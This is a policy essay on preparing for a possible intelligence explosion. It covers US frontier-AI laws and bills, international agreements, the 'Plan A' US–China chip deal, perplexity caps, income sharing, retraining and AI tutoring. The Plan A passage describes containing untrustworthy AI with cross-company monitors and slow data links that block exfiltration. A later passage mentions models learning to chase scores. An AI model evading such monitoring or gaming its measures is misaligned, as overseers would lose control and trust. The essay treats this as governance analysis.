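People can act before settling the date. If Erdil is right that there is a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, a measure that would halve the harm from one is worth taking when the full harm would be more than ten times the measure's cost, because 0.2 × 0.5 is a tenth. For someone who puts the chance at only 2%, the harm would have to be more than 100 times the cost. The required ratio is lower if the measure also does some good without an explosion.

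### Which problems can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. People would have to make decisions much faster. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. AI advisers could help, but elections and treaty negotiations would still take months or years.

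MacAskill and Moorhouse think alignment is not the only problem that needs work in advance, because loss of control is only one of the dangers they foresee. A small group could use obedient AI to seize a country. New weapons could include insect-sized drones, and one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. AI could flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods, or make people so wary that they ignore good arguments too. Governments would also have to decide whether AI systems deserve rights, who may claim resources in space, and how to share enormous new wealth. Some people think only alignment needs early work, because nothing else will matter if a superintelligence has the wrong aims, and one with the right aims can solve every other problem.

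They agree that some of this can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. But a problem needs attention now in any of three cases:

1. **It arrives before the AI that could solve it.** If a group seizes power using moderately capable AI, it may also control the superintelligence that comes later, and nobody else could use that system to remove the group.
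2. **The chance to act ends early.** Treaties take years to negotiate. Rivals may also agree to share power only while neither knows who will win.
3. **Early work changes how useful AI's help will be, or who gets it.** Officials who may not use the best models on sensitive work will gain little from better ones.

A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them give a rival the same amount on average. But if the benefit grows with the square root of the resources, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. Both sides should therefore prefer a deal before the race ends. Afterward the winner has no reason to offer one and may not keep an earlier promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

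The test is useful, but it assumes a fast intelligence explosion. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will take decades, institutions can learn from their mistakes and more problems can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider starting the explosion earlier so that it unfolds more gradually. This is risky because if it still went just as fast, society would have less time to prepare, with no benefit.

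Their most practical advice is to let public servants use good AI and to build tools that improve decisions, such as AI forecasters. When they wrote, the best human forecasters were ahead of AI. The best AI forecasters now roughly tie with professionals, so governments could start using them.

### State laws on the largest developers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of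 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A company's safety framework explains how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models and keeps them secure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

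These laws cost companies little, and they should help outsiders learn of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But the penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earns about every eight minutes at its September rate of $65 billion a year. The definitions also leave gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident. Damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents might not qualify.

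Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told Senate leaders in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. They want the government to set those standards and require independent audits.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

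| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, even before a company uses them internally |

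The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into them. The government could also require a stated level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that violations would bring civil penalties.

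Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. On that forecast, only the emergency power to halt a model would be ready in time. If Erdil's median forecast of 2040 is closer to the truth, regulators would have more than a decade to improve the rules.

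A regulator also needs enough skilled staff. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the testing requirement in another proposal would be only as strong as the ability of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to keep up with testing every release. The institute suggested that with only about five leading companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. This favors the SAFE AI Act's design, provided the government can hire the testers.

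Smaller steps could come sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI track the extent to which AI systems develop their own successors. Monitoring can't stop anything by itself, but it is inexpensive and could give lawmakers some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

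### Agreements between countries

International efforts are at an earlier stage. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The alerts would be useful at any date. But the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

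Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but if superhuman AI is two years away, it is half the time available.

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) reports that very few of the foreign policy experts Brandt and Segal surveyed expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. They thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% said a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Three-quarters expected companies and other nonstate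 actors to gain leverage over governments. These experts know how governments negotiate but have no special insight into AI, and they split almost evenly on whether a few actors or dozens will be able to build the best systems.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces a detailed plan for such a deal, called "Plan A". The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, explains how:

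1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They find existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centers, which use too much electricity to hide easily. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to data centers that both sides can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people.
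5. AI systems at that level work on alignment inside guarded data centers until people can trust more capable ones.

The AI doing the alignment research might not itself be trustworthy, so the plan relies on containing it. Other companies' AI systems would watch everything it did and report anything suspicious to people. The data centers' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The group doesn't think these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the capability ceiling stays below that level.

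Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also want a coalition led by the United States and China, but theirs would halt dangerous advances for as long as it took to make further development safe. Plan A has a schedule because its supporters think a long delay is dangerous too. Agreements can collapse early, as the Iran nuclear deal did after barely two years. The group calculates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach an intelligence explosion in a little over a decade. Better chips and methods could eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

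Plan A's weak points are time and politics. The inspection technology would take a year or two to develop, so it might not be ready before a Superhuman AI Researcher exists unless work speeds up now. A reader of the group's announcement objected that the plan assumes American leaders will accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028 and ignores the chance that the government will take over the companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen, which is a fair defense of publishing the plan but doesn't make the deal more likely.

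### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Companies could also agree on limits themselves. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the measure they suggested, perplexity, came from Pachocki.

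Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigned probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, if it gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16, or 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A lower number is better, but no model can reach 1 on new text, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

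Perplexity takes little computation and needs no human judges. But language models have predicted text better than people for years, so perplexity cannot show when AI overtakes people at anything else. Companies would have to work out which perplexity scores correspond to which abilities, and that relationship could change with each new training method.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. This could make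 the danger worse, since reinforcement learning is also how models learn to chase scores.

These are strong objections to using perplexity alone. A limit that combined it with time horizons, computing power and tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to evade, though harder to agree on. Someone outside the companies would also need to check the results.

Governments should account for companies' self-interest when reading their proposals. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

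### Income, ownership and retraining

In Plan A, AI takes most office jobs and the US government pays every citizen a dividend that rises with the production of computing power. Adjusted for falling prices, the dividend grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Those six doublings in two years depend on economic growth far beyond what any country has experienced. Tying the dividend to AI's growth is more convincing than the amounts, because payments would stay small if AI fell short of expectations.

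Another way to share the gains is public ownership. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to a fund that pays every adult. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund kept them all, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. The fund would grow with AI companies if they came to dominate the economy, and otherwise would work like an ordinary tax. Shareholders would resist, companies might move abroad, and countries without large AI companies would gain little.

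People often worry that regular payments would discourage work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payments made people about two percentage points less likely to work and cut their hours by a little over one a week. These effects are modest, but jobs were available during the experiment, so it cannot show how people would live if most jobs disappeared.

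Retraining works best when it leads to specific jobs that employers need to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that they raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. Suppose a worker gives up six months' pay to take a free course. A 39% raise recovers the lost pay in about 15 months, but a 14% raise takes more than three and a half years. Retraining is therefore a good investment only if the new job lasts, which is uncertain if AI may soon do that job too. Shorter courses, or pay during training, reduce the worker's risk.

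### AI tutors and school bans

Schools have to prepare children for working lives that will last into the 2070s, with little idea of what work will be like. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (June 2026) | Sierra Leone, eight weeks, led by teachers | Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
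| Liu and colleagues (October 2026), *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* | 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and the loss at the university would move one down to about the 36th. The Sierra Leone gain amounts to more than a year of typical progress, but Google was testing its own product, and the strongest students gained most. Students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. Providing a tutor is evidently not enough, and a teacher who builds lessons around it may matter more than the software.

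In September New York City, the largest American school district, announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers on the subject, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A ban prevents both uses, but it is easy to reverse, so it is a reasonable precaution for young children. A rule against having AI do the assignment would fit the evidence better.

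### What individuals can do

For adults who want to learn something, the same review supports asking AI for explanations and practice and then doing the work themselves. This habit may also help them keep skills they would need if the AI were wrong or unavailable.

AI can help people check what they believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. Later work suggested that the effect came mainly from the facts the AI supplied. Someone using AI this way should therefore ask for the facts behind an answer, and look up the important ones because a persuasive AI can also mislead.

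People who build AI have more influence than most. The Whitesides bill responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of AI companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers go further and organize, so they can collectively refuse to work for companies that cross agreed lines. They would need to organize soon, because they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

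There is much less evidence about which career or investment will do best. Even a forecaster who is right about AI's abilities may be wrong about how quickly employers adopt it, so one predicted date is a poor reason to give up a good career.

### How the measures compare

Here "never" means that AI keeps improving but does not surpass the best people at nearly everything:

| Who acts | Measure | Superhuman AI in two years | In twenty years | Never |
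|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Incident reports and audits | Useful at once, but weak | Useful if lawmakers update the rules | Still reveal ordinary failures |
| Governments | Tests, with power to block a model | Perhaps only emergency powers in time | Strong if testers keep up | Some cost and delay, but fewer harmful products |
| Governments | Better AI tools for officials | Useful if officials get them quickly | Useful | Useful |
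| Governments | Plan A's chip agreement | Probably too late without a very fast start | Useful, but hard to maintain for so long | Mostly wasted |
| Governments | Public ownership fund | Small at first | Could pay large dividends | An ordinary tax and payment |
| AI companies | Agreed limits on capability | Useful only if they agree within months | Useful with a better yardstick | Little effect |
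| Employers and governments | Retraining for specific jobs | May not pay for itself | Pays off if the job lasts | Pays off |
| Schools | Teacher-led AI tutoring | Little time to help | Promising but unproven | Promising but unproven |
| Individuals | Using AI to learn and check facts | Useful at once | Useful | Useful |

Because retraining is most useful if human jobs last and a public fund is most useful if they don't, a government that doesn't know when AI will outperform people has good reason to pay for both. It should also start the fund early, because a fund that gains 2.5% of each company a year would own only about 5% after two years, when people might already need the money.
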